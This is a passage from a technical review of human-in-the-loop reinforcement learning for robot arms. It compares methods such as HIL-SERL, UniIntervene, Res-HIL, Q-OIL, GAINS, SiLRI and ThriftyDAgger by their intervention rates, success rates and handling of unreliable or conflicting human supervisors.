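The way training passes credit back from a success to earlier steps probably explains this. If the arm jams the card against the edge of the slot, and the operator frees it and pushes it in, training can raise the value of jamming because a success soon followed, even though the arm couldn't have finished from there alone. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*, describe this fault in a related method that learns from recorded outcomes. Their own method treats up to ten of the arm's steps before each intervention as worse than what a policy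 trained on successful human examples would have done. It also lets the operator mark situations from which the arm can't recover. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) traces the same fault to methods that treat every step of a rescued attempt alike.

The advice is hard to follow at the start, when an untrained arm needs the most help. Luo and colleagues say that their early interventions were long and sparse, and that shorter ones were enough later. They therefore seem to accept long interventions early on and to warn only against continuing them as training progresses.

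### What the arms learned, and how fast

For most tasks, Luo and colleagues compared HIL-SERL with an HG-DAgger policy that had the same number of practice attempts and a similar number of interventions. They tested each policy 100 times per task. The table shows six of the tasks.

| Task | Training time | Success, HG-DAgger | Success, HIL-SERL | Time per success, HG-DAgger | Time per success, HIL-SERL |
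|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 2.5 h | 26% | 100% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
| Press a cable into a clip | 1.25 h | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Fit a car dashboard panel (two arms) | 2 h | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Pass an object between two arms | 2.5 h | 79% | 100% | 16.1 s | 13.6 s |
| Fit a timing belt (two arms) | 6 h | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |

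Across all tasks, HIL-SERL succeeded 100% of the time and took 5.4 seconds on average, while imitation succeeded 49.7% of the time and took 9.6 seconds. Training took between 1 and 2.5 hours for every task except the timing belt. These are strong results for learning on real machines, but the conditions were narrow. The memory card's starting position varied by only a few centimetres and degrees, and Luo and colleagues did not test the arms in unstructured surroundings.

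To find out how much the corrections contributed, they trained a version with 200 demonstrations and no corrections. It inserted the memory card 48% of the time and never fitted the dashboard panel. A version with neither demonstrations nor corrections failed at every task. But the version with 200 demonstrations flipped an object in a pan every time, a movement too quick for anyone to correct usefully. The arm also learned to whip a block out of a Jenga tower from 30 demonstrations and practice, without corrections. Corrections seem to matter most in slow, precise work where the arm has to react to contact.

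### Demonstrate first, then intervene

HIL-SERL's order of guidance, demonstrations followed by interventions, was tried earlier on a simulated drone. In *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018) had four people teach the drone to land on a small platform. In one condition they only demonstrated. In another they only intervened, starting with an untrained drone. In the third they demonstrated for the first half of the attempts, then supervised the rest and took over with a joystick when the drone went wrong.

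After 20 attempts, the drone trained in two stages landed successfully 90.25% of the time, compared with 76.25% for demonstrations alone. Intervention alone did worst, because the person had to correct a drone that was moving almost at random. Two-stage training also used 32% less human steering data on average across the training lengths, since the drone flew part of each supervised attempt itself. With only four attempts, the three methods did about equally well.

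Earlier methods such as DAgger had also started from demonstrations, but Goecks and colleagues believed they were the first to show that demonstrations followed by interventions work better than demonstrations alone for the same number of attempts. Their drone learned purely by imitation. They proposed adding reinforcement learning as a later stage, and HIL-SERL includes it. Both methods require a person to watch the agent the whole time, a limitation Goecks and colleagues acknowledged.

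### The intervention rate as a measure of fading

Luo and colleagues track HIL-SERL's intervention rate, which is the share of steps in an attempt that the operator controls, averaged over the last 20 attempts. The method has no timetable for withdrawing the operator. On the tasks they plotted, the rate eventually fell to zero during training, while the success rate rose to 100%. With HG-DAgger the rate did not fall consistently, so the operator kept intervening without the policy steadily improving.

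The curve depends on the operator's behaviour as well as the arm's skill, since an operator who gets tired or more tolerant will intervene less. Here skill is the better explanation, because an arm that succeeds every time with no interventions is doing the task itself. Luo and colleagues point out that HG-DAgger's success rate during training probably overstates the policy's skill, because many of those successes included human help.

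The rate also counts only the time the operator spends steering. In the last part of a run, when the rate is zero, the operator still has to watch in case the arm fails, so the oversight load falls more slowly than the rate.

### How the cost looks over a whole run

*UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, measured HIL-SERL's demands differently. The group trained HIL-SERL on five tasks of its own and calculated the share of the robot's steps that a person controlled over three complete training runs. The average was 34.3%, with a low of 28.7% for picking up an eggplant and a high of 49.8% for folding a towel.

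The 34.3% is an average over the whole run, while the curve shows the rate at each moment, so the curve can still end at zero. If the rate fell in a straight line from 70% to zero, for example, the average would be 35%. In Luo and colleagues' run on the memory card, the arm took 32,000 steps, or about 53 minutes of movement. At 34.3%, the operator would have steered for about 18 of those minutes. The 20 demonstrations at the start would have taken just over three minutes at most. Most of the human work therefore comes during practice, even if it has stopped by the end.

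A later test by the same group, reported in *UniIntervene++*, is harder to reconcile. HIL-SERL's average intervention rate there was 54.03%, on a different but overlapping set of tasks. A rate that fell steadily from 100% to zero would average only 50%. Either the operators kept control of most steps for a long time, or training ended before they could hand over. The second seems likely on at least some tasks, because the arms' average final success rate was 83.67%, compared with the 100% that Luo and colleagues reached.

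The operator's habits or the details of the set-up may matter just as much. Both papers test HIL-SERL on wiping a whiteboard with the same type of arm, and both report a final success rate of 85%, but the intervention rate was 30.5% in one and 63.11% in the other. A single intervention rate is therefore not a reliable predictor of how much intervention someone else would need to provide. Operators also differ in how well they correct, which becomes a separate problem when several of them train the same arm.

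### Letting software do the correcting

Deng and colleagues argue that most human effort goes into attempts that are safe but getting nowhere. Their system, UniIntervene, detects such attempts and corrects them itself. A model trained beforehand on successful and failed recordings estimates the arm's progress, V, on a scale from 0 to 1. The system then estimates a risk from the last eight steps:

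R = (1 − V) × Σ 0.9ⁱ × (0.005 − ΔVᵢ)

ΔVᵢ is the change in progress i steps ago, and 0.005 is the progress expected in one step. Suppose V has been stuck at 0.3 for eight steps. Each shortfall is 0.005, the weights add up to about 5.7, and R is 0.7 × 0.005 × 5.7, or about 0.02. If V had been rising by 0.01 a step to reach 0.3, R would be about −0.02. A network predicts R as the arm moves, and the software takes over when the prediction reaches zero. A brief dip doesn't trigger a takeover if the arm has otherwise made good progress.

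The software chooses where to steer the arm by searching 120 cases from earlier recordings (240 for the towel). Each case pairs a poor situation with a better one that the arm reached later in the same attempt. The software finds the case whose poor situation is most like the present one, and a separate policy, trained by imitation, steers the arm towards the better situation. The arm's main policy then learns from the recovery. A person still takes over if the arm does something unsafe or unfamiliar.

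Human control fell from 34.3% to 14.6% of steps, and average success rose from 81% to 88%. With 20 test attempts on each of five tasks, the improvement is seven more successes in 100 attempts and could be partly luck. The drop in human control is larger and appeared on every task. The human control figures exclude any human work that went into the earlier recordings.

#### One demonstration in place of an operator

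Liu, Yu and colleagues (*One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) replace the operator's corrections with rules based on a single recorded path. Their system, AutoSERL, compares the hand's position with a short stretch of that path, which moves forward during the attempt. If the hand is more than 2 cm away, the system moves it to the nearest point on that stretch, unless this would take it backwards. If the arm stops making progress near the object, the system moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration.

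AutoSERL stops intervening for the rest of training once the arm completes an attempt with fewer than ten interventions. On a drawer-opening task, an arm that kept its guidance throughout training performed best after about 19,500 steps and then got worse. Liu and colleagues think it had come to rely on the corrections. Ending guidance earlier, after an attempt with fewer than 50 interventions, also gave worse results than waiting for an attempt with fewer than ten.

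AutoSERL succeeded in 50 out of 50 tests on each of six tasks, after 8 to 45 minutes of training. HIL-SERL needed 6 to 70 minutes to reach the same standard and was faster only at inserting a USB plug. On one plug-insertion task, AutoSERL's trained policy took 54 steps, compared with 99 in its single demonstration, so the arm did more than copy its example. But the starting positions did not vary in the comparison with HIL-SERL, and a person still had to mark which attempts had succeeded.

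#### Choosing between kinds of help

The arm in *UniIntervene++* has two sources of automated help. *Trajectory correction* steers it towards a point on a successful demonstration. *CodePolicy* is a program that carries out a plan for the task, such as "open the gripper, line up, grasp", using the estimated positions of the objects. A scheduler learns Q-values for using each source or leaving the arm's own policy in control. The scheduler's reward is the task reward minus small penalties for using help and for long actions.

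Good help can make it hard to tell how capable the arm has become, so the system periodically has the arm work unassisted for a short stretch and measures its progress along the demonstrated path. The system lengthens this stretch after several passes in a row and shortens it after a safety failure or a large deviation. On a task of moving a ring, the share of time under the arm's own policy rose from 35.78% to 90.51% during training, while that policy's success rate rose from zero to 88.33%.

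The four methods did as follows on the same five tasks:

| Method | Steps under human control | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 54.03% | 83.67% |
| AutoSERL | 14.29% | 73.67% |
| UniIntervene | 18.84% | 83.67% |
| UniIntervene++ | 0.77% | 89.67% |

In the last row, people did almost none of the intervening during training because software did most of it. With UniIntervene++, software or a person controlled 56.04% of steps, slightly more than the share that people controlled with HIL-SERL.

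### What is lost without the operator

An operator can deal with a failure that no one has recorded, but software of this kind often can't. In the ring task, AutoSERL's gripper sometimes closed without grasping the ring. The system moved the hand back to the demonstrated path, and the arm continued to the destination without the ring. An operator would have seen at once that the gripper was empty. *UniIntervene++* avoided the failure because its CodePolicy could reopen the gripper and try again. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that one recorded path can't cover varied failures, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't cover failures missing from its store of cases.

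UniIntervene also checks for a lack of progress, but an arm can make good progress towards its goal and still be about to damage something. Both UniIntervene and UniIntervene++ therefore keep a person available to take over.

The need for human knowledge also moves to an earlier stage. Someone has to choose AutoSERL's recovery points and distance limits, and it performed worse when the limits were smaller or larger than those chosen. UniIntervene++ needs a plan for each task. In tests on two tasks, it always failed without CodePolicy and succeeded about half the time without trajectory correction. The intervention rate doesn't count this preparation, so a rate of 0.77% doesn't mean the method needs almost no human effort.

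### Giving the operator less to correct

Another way to reduce the load is to keep the operator but start with an arm that has already partly learned the task. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) first trains a policy by imitation on 20 demonstrations and then freezes it. During practice, a second policy learns a *residual*, an adjustment added to the frozen policy's movement. If the frozen policy would move the hand 2 mm to the right and the operator moves it 5 mm to the left, the residual should be 7 mm to the left. The second policy learns directly from such examples as well as from the task reward.

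The residual starts at zero, so the arm begins with the skill it learned by imitation. The system also subtracts a small reward penalty from each of the three steps before a takeover (0.018, then 0.03, then 0.05). A success earns 10, so these penalties mark bad steps without outweighing the goal. The system applies them only for the first two takeovers in an attempt, so that an arm that needs a lot of help doesn't collect mostly penalties.

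| Task | HIL-SERL, 10 minutes | Res-HIL, 10 minutes | HIL-SERL, final | Res-HIL, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg in a hole, easy | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Peg in a hole, hard | 30% | 64% | 94% | 96% |
| Fit a vent lid | 10% | 50% | 84% | 100% |
| Route and plug in a cable, two cameras | 0% | 66% | 0% | 88% |
| Route and plug in a cable, three cameras | 0% | 92% | 0% | 100% |

Training lasted 20 minutes for the easy peg task and 45 minutes for the others, so HIL-SERL's zero scores on the cable task show that it learns long tasks slowly, not that it could never learn them. With Res-HIL, the operator's share of control fell almost to zero on the easy peg task. On the hard peg task the operator had to help for longer, though generally less than with HIL-SERL.

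An arm that learns from outcomes can outperform its operator, but it can also drop steps that the operator had a reason for, as the vent lid task shows. The arm was supposed to insert one edge and then the other, because forcing the lid could damage it. HIL-SERL sometimes pushed the lid straight through instead. Iavorskaia and colleagues did not count those attempts as successes, so its success rate was 84% rather than 100%. It took 2.04 seconds per success, against 5.98 for Res-HIL. A likely explanation is that Res-HIL's frozen policy had already learned the proper order from the demonstrations, while HIL-SERL was freer to find a faster way.

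Res-HIL may not save the operator much time compared with recording more demonstrations. Recording 100 demonstrations of the cable task took about an hour, so the 20 that Res-HIL uses would take about 12 minutes. With 45 minutes of supervised practice, the operator would be present for about 57 minutes. Res-HIL was more reliable, though, succeeding 88% of the time with two cameras and 100% with three, compared with 80% and 92% for imitation from 100 demonstrations. The operator also spends much of the time watching instead of steering.

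## Several people correcting the same robot

In the last section, one operator usually trained each arm, but a robot in a warehouse or clinic will probably have several supervisors, who may step in at different moments, correct with different skill, or want different results. Few studies have several people correct the same robot. More often, researchers give each person a separate copy to train, which shows how people differ but not how one robot responds to their combined corrections.

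### What eight supervisors did

In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot arm while it trained with HIL-SERL. All eight already knew how to steer a robot remotely. Each person supervised one run on each of three tasks, for a total of 24 runs and about 200,000 steps. People controlled the arm for about 40,000 of those steps. To judge their timing and corrections, the researchers trained a reference policy for each task and used its estimate of how close any situation was to success.

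Simulated supervisors, such as those in the RLIF experiments, often step in when the robot's current action is poor. The eight people seemed to react instead to stalled progress over several steps. The robot's actions were about as good, relative to the best available, when people took over as when they left it alone. But they tended to take over after a stretch in which the estimate had levelled off or dropped.

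The researchers turned this into a rule for simulated supervisors that makes a takeover more likely if the estimate has changed by less than a threshold over the last nine steps. On data held back from the fitting, the rule caught 61% of intervention steps, and 17.5% of the steps it flagged were actual interventions. A rule based on poor actions caught 45%, and 11% of its flags were correct. Progress therefore predicts interventions better than poor actions do, but only weakly. The best-fitting threshold was negative (−0.158), so the rule responds more when the estimate falls than when it stays flat. The participants' task was to step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress, which may have produced part of the pattern.

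Other studies also suggest that takeovers depend on what came before them. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) describes a model trained on the robot's states just before people took over. It detected 17 of 36 takeovers in new data from a marker-insertion task. In ten runs without a supervisor, it fired every time, while a model trained on the states during corrections never fired.

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, cite their earlier finding that people step in sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when a robot looks more competent. If that holds generally, the intervention rate can overstate how much help an improving robot needs.

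#### The quality of the corrections

The eight people's corrections were often poor. After a correction, the robot would need on average 3.16 times as many steps to finish as it would after the best action, compared with 1.91 times as many for actions in full demonstrations by people. In 30% of the takeovers, the robot ended further from success than it began.

The results by participant show the same pattern for all eight:

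- Progress was lower before takeovers than at other times.
- Corrections were costlier than demonstrations.
- The person's action was better than the robot's own in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the person.

The lowest figure is barely better than a coin toss. These figures describe the guidance, not how well each person's robot learned.

The corrections also differed from what the robot eventually learned. In the same situations, the finished policy chose actions with a higher estimated value than the person's, although both succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time. Teegavarapu and colleagues think the person and the policy often used different valid solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or the right. This weakens the evidence that corrections were poor, because the reference policy may undervalue a grasp it doesn't use. Some of the low-scoring corrections may have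 been good steps towards another solution.

### Why the average of two good corrections can be useless

Suppose a bottle stands directly in front of the gripper. One supervisor moves the hand 4 cm to the left to grasp the bottle from that side, and another moves it 4 cm to the right. Write left as −4 and right as +4. A policy that outputs a single movement and learns by imitation usually minimises the squared distance to the recorded movements:

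- Moving left gives 0² + 8² = 64, and moving right gives the same.
- Moving straight ahead gives 4² + 4² = 32.

Training therefore teaches the robot to go straight ahead, and the gripper hits the bottle. If three corrections go left for every one that goes right, the best output is the average, (3 × −4 + 4) / 4 = −2, which may still be too close to the bottle to grasp it. A policy that can represent both options avoids averaging them, but it may choose left at one step and right at the next.

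*Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning* (2022) describes a problem with robots that learn from several people. When a new person adds a few demonstrations that conflict with the existing ones, retraining fits the policy to both ways of doing the task. The paper also cites findings that data from one demonstrator can train a better policy than the same amount from several.

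### Q-OIL: corrections as hints

Q-OIL, short for Q-Optimistic Intervention Learning, uses corrections to suggest where the robot should explore. It updates the robot's parameters by reinforcement learning, with a reward for finishing the task, and makes three additions:

1. Each step that a person controls earns a small bonus b. In the main experiments b was 0.025.
2. The robot keeps two value estimates. The task estimate ignores the bonus and learns as in HIL-SERL. Training moves the optimistic estimate towards r + b + γ × Q_task(s′, a′), where Q_task is the task estimate.
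3. The policy learns to choose actions with a high optimistic value, with a light push towards imitating the corrections.

With HIL-SERL, credit for a long rescue seems to reach the mistake that came before it. The second estimate prevents this. Suppose success is worth 1 point, the bonus b for each corrected step is 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.99. The robot makes a mistake, and a person then controls it for ten steps. With a single estimate, the ten bonuses add about 0.95 to the value of the mistake, almost as much as a success, so the robot would learn to get into trouble in order to be rescued. In Q-OIL, the optimistic estimate calculates future value from the task estimate, which contains no bonuses, so each corrected step gains 0.1 but the mistake gains nothing. In the researchers' simulations, a version with a single estimate got worse as the bonus increased, while the full method's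 success was stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5.

The bonus needs no schedule for fading, because training draws stored steps at random and corrected steps gradually become a smaller share of the data once people stop intervening. If a person controls 2,000 of the first 5,000 steps and none after that, corrected steps make up 40% of the stored data after 5,000 steps, 20% after 10,000 and 10% after 20,000. The robot's own repetitions of a corrected action, which earn no bonus, also dilute the bonus's effect.

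Four people then compared Q-OIL with five other methods, including HIL-SERL, HG-DAgger and RLIF, on two simulated tasks. Q-OIL had the highest final success rate and needed fewer interventions. HIL-SERL and RLIF did not learn the tasks within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps allowed, but HIL-SERL's memory-card task needed much longer training than that.

With one supervisor and a real arm, Q-OIL's success rate was 10 to 50% higher than the other methods' on three tasks. Q-OIL also improved a large pretrained policy for two arms. After training, the arms put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50% of tests, compared with 0% for a method that combined imitation with reinforcement learning. The person controlled 18.1% of the training steps, against 25.2% with the other method.

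HG-DAgger was competitive with Q-OIL when the simulated supervisors were perfect, and Q-OIL's lead was largest when they were weakest. Q-OIL therefore seems to suit supervisors of mixed skill, although the researchers did not have several people take turns correcting one robot.

### Two other ways to use unreliable interventions

A person's timing can vary, as can their skill. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed two operators 100 videos of a robot failing at various tasks. Each operator watched every video five times and marked when they would step in. For both operators, more than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second between viewings. For one of them, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. On an arm that acts ten times a second, a 3.3-second delay puts RLIF's penalty about 33 steps late.

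*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which describes a fleet of 96 robots, filters out the least reliable data to reduce the influence of hesitant or abrupt human actions around each takeover. GAINS instead keeps all takeovers and allows for the variation among them.

#### GAINS: planning for the worse outcomes

GAINS gives the robot 10 points for success and takes away 1 for the step just before an intervention. It then learns the distribution of total points that might follow an action, whereas an ordinary Q-value records only the average. To act, the robot draws several candidate actions from its policy, averages the lower part of each action's distribution and carries out the action with the highest average.

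Suppose a robot can push a box in two ways, each with ten equally likely outcomes. The first push scores 9 in seven cases and −1 in the other three, an average of 6. The second scores 5.5 every time. An ordinary Q-value favours the first. If the robot counts only the lowest seven outcomes, the first push averages (3 × −1 + 4 × 9) / 7 = 4.7 and the second 5.5, so it chooses the second. An action that sometimes triggers a takeover will therefore look worse than a safer one, even though the robot has no model of when people react.

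On a simulated task of arranging boxes, GAINS reached a 94% success rate, a reported 44% above RLIF and 67% above HIL-SERL. Without the cautious choice of actions, success fell by 13.4%. On two simpler tasks, a method that imitates corrections did about as well as GAINS. In all the simulations, people decided only when to intervene and trained policies supplied the corrective actions, so these tests provide little evidence about clumsy corrections. On two real-robot tasks, people both decided when to intervene and supplied the corrections, and GAINS passed 90% success within 35 to 60 minutes.

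#### SiLRI: imitating people where they are consistent

Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, start from the corrective actions. They found that operators act consistently in easy situations, such as picking up a decorative knot, and inconsistently where the task needs precision. Their method, SiLRI, fits a bell curve to all the demonstrations and corrections, with an average action and a spread σ for each situation. The robot's action a should then satisfy

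‖a − average action‖² ≤ 6σ + 0.1

where ‖·‖² adds up the squared differences over the six dimensions of movement, and σ is the average spread across them. If the robot is outside this limit, training gradually gives more weight to imitation in that situation. If it is inside, imitation loses weight and the robot relies more on its Q-values.

In the bottle example, suppose half the corrections go to −0.8 and half to +0.8 on SiLRI's scale, and people agree closely on the other five dimensions, with a spread of 0.05. The average sideways movement is 0 and its spread is 0.8, so σ = (0.8 + 5 × 0.05) / 6 = 0.175, and the limit is 6 × 0.175 + 0.1 = 1.15. Either grasp has a squared distance of 0.64 from the average, which is within the limit, so the robot may choose whichever earns more reward. SiLRI thus handles disagreement by constraining the robot less. But any remaining imitation still pulls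 the robot towards the useless middle, because one bell curve can't represent two separate solutions.

On the task of hanging the knot on a hook, SiLRI succeeded every time after 60 minutes, while HG-DAgger dropped to 40% as poor corrections accumulated. Zhao and colleagues also had a skilled and an unskilled operator train separate robots to push a T-shaped block. The skilled operator needed 99 steps to complete the task and the unskilled one needed 125. Between 50 and 60 minutes into training, SiLRI's success rate stayed around 74% across the two operators. HG-DAgger averaged 63% at 60 minutes, with a range down to 40%. With two operators and one task, this is only weak evidence that SiLRI tolerates differences in skill.

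#### A written procedure for stepping in

Zhao and colleagues found that operators who intervene after every small mistake make the robot depend on help. They therefore wrote a procedure for when to intervene:

1. Take over completely for the first three to five attempts and finish the task each time.
2. After that, if the robot goes badly off course, leave it alone until the attempt times out.
3. If it goes badly off course twice in the same place, step in on the next attempt at the point where the error begins.
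4. If it fails five attempts in a row, demonstrate the whole task on the next one.

This procedure asks operators to watch a failing robot without helping, whereas the eight participants in the Q-OIL study tended to do the opposite. The researchers acknowledge that no one can follow it strictly, and they did not compare it with unrestricted intervention. It could still help a team of supervisors, because shared rules might reduce differences in timing before an algorithm has to handle them. The procedure assumes safety limits on the robot's movements, so it wouldn't suit a car in traffic.

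| | Q-OIL | GAINS | SiLRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may be unreliable | The corrective action | Mainly the timing | The corrective action, where people vary |
| Effect of a takeover | A bonus for each corrected step | A penalty for the step before | New data on how people act in that situation |
| Does the policy imitate corrections? | Lightly | No | More where people are consistent |

### Telling supervisors apart

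None of these three methods uses the identity of the person who made a correction. If the system knows, it can give more weight to better supervisors. For simple "right" or "wrong" votes, this extends the formula for critique. Suppose one supervisor is right 90% of the time and calls an action right, while another is right 60% of the time and calls it wrong. If they judge independently and the action was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, the probability that it is right is

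(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.86

Someone who is right only 20% of the time is also useful, because the system can treat their "wrong" as evidence that an action was right. But these percentages are hard to estimate. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) presents a method that estimates each trainer's reliability during learning, even when some trainers are adversarial. The method learned almost as fast as a version that was given the true reliabilities. However, it assumes that a trainer's reliability is the same in every situation, which SiLRI's data on precise movements contradict.

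The problem is harder in imitation learning because demonstrations contain no votes. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022) introduces ILEED, which estimates each demonstrator's skill level together with the policy, using both simulated and human demonstrations. Letting skill vary by situation did not help in three of the four experiments but was important in the fourth, which combined several skills.

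*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a later method, LEOS-IL, which trains a model to predict who produced each step. Steps typical of some people but not others then help separate good behaviour from bad. This doesn't show which group is good, so an expert checks up to five examples. In tests with six simulated demonstrators, the method estimated skill almost perfectly when the demonstrators ranged from 10% to 90% good steps. When all six were between 5% and 15%, the errors were 0.03 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as large as the skill levels themselves. Further practice corrected most of the resulting mislabelled steps.

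LEOS-IL's model also assumes that every good step comes from one best policy. If that policy grasps from the left, the model could rate a skilled person who grasps from the right as unskilled. *Active Imitation Learning from Multiple Non-Deterministic Teachers* (2020) comes closer to handling this case by distinguishing variation in one teacher's actions from differences between teachers.

#### Judging the help afterwards

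In another approach, people judge help after it is given, when they have more time. Xue, An and Yan, in *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, let the agent decide when to hand over control. The person says whether the request was well timed and whether their latest takeover was better than their previous one. The agent never trains on the person's actions, only on a penalty for the step before each handover. Xue and colleagues tested this with programs of varying skill and with inexperienced people, and report safer training and better policies than earlier methods. Each person compares only their own takeovers, so the method doesn't settle which of two people is right.

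*Multi-trainer Interactive Reinforcement Learning System* (2022) comes closer to adjudication. The system keeps a trust level for each trainer and combines their "good" and "bad" votes, weighted by trust, into a reward. It also rechecks feedback it had marked as unreliable by asking more and different trainers. Settling disputes by weighted vote works only if the question has one correct answer.

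### When supervisors want different things

Two supervisors who grasp a bottle from different sides to put it in the same box disagree about the method but share a goal, and a check for whether the bottle reached the box can let the robot use either grasp. If they want it in different boxes, the check has to accept one box or both. Q-OIL would give both people's corrections a bonus, SiLRI would loosen its limit, and a method that weights people by skill might classify the person with the less common goal as incompetent.

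People can differ about goals even when they watch the same robot. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots learning and asked how they would help. Some wanted to change how a robot moved, for example by slowing it down. Others cared about results, such as not breaking vases, or wanted the robot to know more about its surroundings. Some chose to hold back so that the robot could become independent. The participants couldn't intervene, so their answers describe what they intended to do, not corrections they made.

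In *Who Taught the Robot That?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026), simulated users take turns correcting one robot. The robot carries an object through one of two gaps in a wall and puts it down in a goal area. User A wants the low gap and a low drop position, B wants the high gap and a high drop position, and C wants the high gap, a middle position and slow driving. All three count as success, so the task reward can't be used to choose between them.

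The robot's behaviour then depends partly on the order of the corrections. When the researchers mixed all the stored corrections together and retrained, the robot followed whoever had gone first in each round more closely than a robot trained on the sessions in order did. When they reversed the order, retraining on the mixed corrections favoured user C instead of user A. This suggests that ordinary training favours recent corrections, so when people disagree, the robot can end up following whoever corrected it last.

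The study also included a harmful user, H, who wanted the object just outside the goal area. On a simulated arm, a robot trained by A, B and H succeeded in 33% of attempts, compared with 60% for one trained without H. After H left, the remaining users soon corrected the bad drops, but H's influence on which gap the robot chose lasted longer. Even when everyone else preferred the other gap, the robot still chose H's gap 10 percentage points more often after eight rounds than a robot trained without H. H's old corrections were still in the training data, and deleting them reduced the difference to 1 point.

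Keeping a separate model for each person didn't avoid this problem in Pathak and Krishna's study. They gave each user a small add-on network that trained only during that user's sessions. Deleting one user's add-on reduced the arm's success rate from 76% to 2%, because each add-on had learned to work alongside the others.

Finding out who taught the robot a habit was also hard. Removing each user in turn and replaying the training identified one clearly harmful user among three in 85% to 95% of runs. With six users who had random preferences, the same method produced a ranking of their influence that had a correlation of only 0.25 with the true ranking, no better than counting each person's corrections. These users were programs with fixed preferences, and real people would probably be harder to trace.

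Two proposals address conflicting preferences. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) proposes learning a small set of reward models to represent people who want different things, as a compromise between one policy for everyone and one for each person. Its developers have not yet tested the method on real people's preferences or physical robots. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) treats each preference as a claim that other arguments support or attack. The robot adds what it observes about the situation, and the strengths of the arguments determine which preference wins. In the evaluation, changing the starting strengths could affect the outcome, so whoever sets them has considerable influence over which preference wins.

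## Sharing one supervisor among several robots

Companies that run many robots usually have too few people to supervise them. *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) names Amazon, Waymo and Zoox among the firms whose remote staff step in when a robot gets stuck. Human gating suits such firms badly because the supervisor must watch one robot all the time. Even if that robot needs steering for only one minute in ten, the supervisor can't safely spend the other nine on a second robot.

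Agent gating frees those minutes, so the problem becomes how to divide the supervisor's time among the robots. Dialogue agents faced a similar problem when they had only a limited number of turns with a teacher.

### What a call costs

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, write the supervisor's burden as

burden = C × (L + I)

C is the number of times control passes to the person, I is the number of steps the person steers each time, and L is the number of steps lost in switching there and back. If L is 10, four calls of 5 steps each take 4 × (5 + 10) = 60 steps, and one call of 30 steps takes 30 + 10 = 40. The single call takes less time in total, although the person steers for 30 steps instead of 20.

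Earlier agent-gated methods did little to limit switching or misjudged when help was needed. SafeDAgger hands control to the supervisor when it predicts that the robot's action would differ too much from the supervisor's, and takes it back as soon as the predicted difference is small again, so control can switch back and forth repeatedly. LazyDAgger waits for a much smaller difference before returning control to the robot. But the size of the difference is a poor guide to danger, because a small difference can ruin a grasp while a large one is harmless when the gripper is moving through empty air.

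### ThriftyDAgger: two reasons to call

ThriftyDAgger gives each situation two scores.

- **Novelty.** Five copies of the policy, each trained on a different random sample of the person's data, all propose an action. The score is the variance of their proposals, averaged over the parts of the action.
- **Risk.** A Q-function estimates the probability that the robot will reach its goal from here, slightly discounted for delay. The risk is 1 minus that estimate.

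Risk matters because some familiar situations are still difficult. A robot may have seen a ring wedged against a peg many times and still be bad at freeing it.

The robot asks for help if either score is above its threshold. The person sets the thresholds indirectly, by choosing the share of steps at which the robot may ask for help. If that share is 1%, then 1% of the robot's past situations scored above each threshold, or 50 out of 5,000.

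The person keeps control until the robot's proposed action is close to the person's and the risk is below the median of the robot's past situations. This is a much stricter standard than the threshold for calling the person.

Suppose the novelty threshold is 5, the risk threshold is 0.6, and each action is a sideways movement in millimetres. If the five copies propose 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3, the average is 2 and the variance is 0.4. If they propose −2, 0, 2, 4 and 6, the average is still 2, but the variance is 8, above the novelty threshold, so the robot calls the supervisor. The robot gets control back when the squared difference between the action it proposes and the supervisor's action is below 1 and the risk is below 0.2.

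| Step | Who is in control | Novelty | Squared difference | Risk | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Robot | 0.4 | – | 0.15 | Robot carries on |
| 2 | Robot | 0.6 | – | 0.70 | Robot calls: the situation is familiar but success is unlikely |
| 3 | Person | – | 4.0 | 0.50 | Person keeps control |
| 4 | Person | – | 0.5 | 0.35 | Person keeps control: the risk is still above 0.2 |
| 5 | Person | – | 0.3 | 0.12 | Robot takes over |

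With a single risk threshold of 0.6, the robot would have taken over at step 4 and might soon have called again.

After each attempt, the policy retrains on all the person's actions. The thresholds also move with the robot's own record, so a robot that improves will still ask for help at roughly the worst 1% of its steps. To fade out the help, the person has to lower that share. Hoque and colleagues suggest a lower share at night, when staff are scarce, and a higher one in training than in later use.

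### What the budget does and doesn't limit

The researchers compared methods on a simulated arm that threads a ring over a peg. Each began with 30 demonstrations and then ran for 10,000 steps. Afterwards, the trained robot did the task 100 times alone.

| Method | Calls or takeovers | Steps under the person's control | Success alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 48% |
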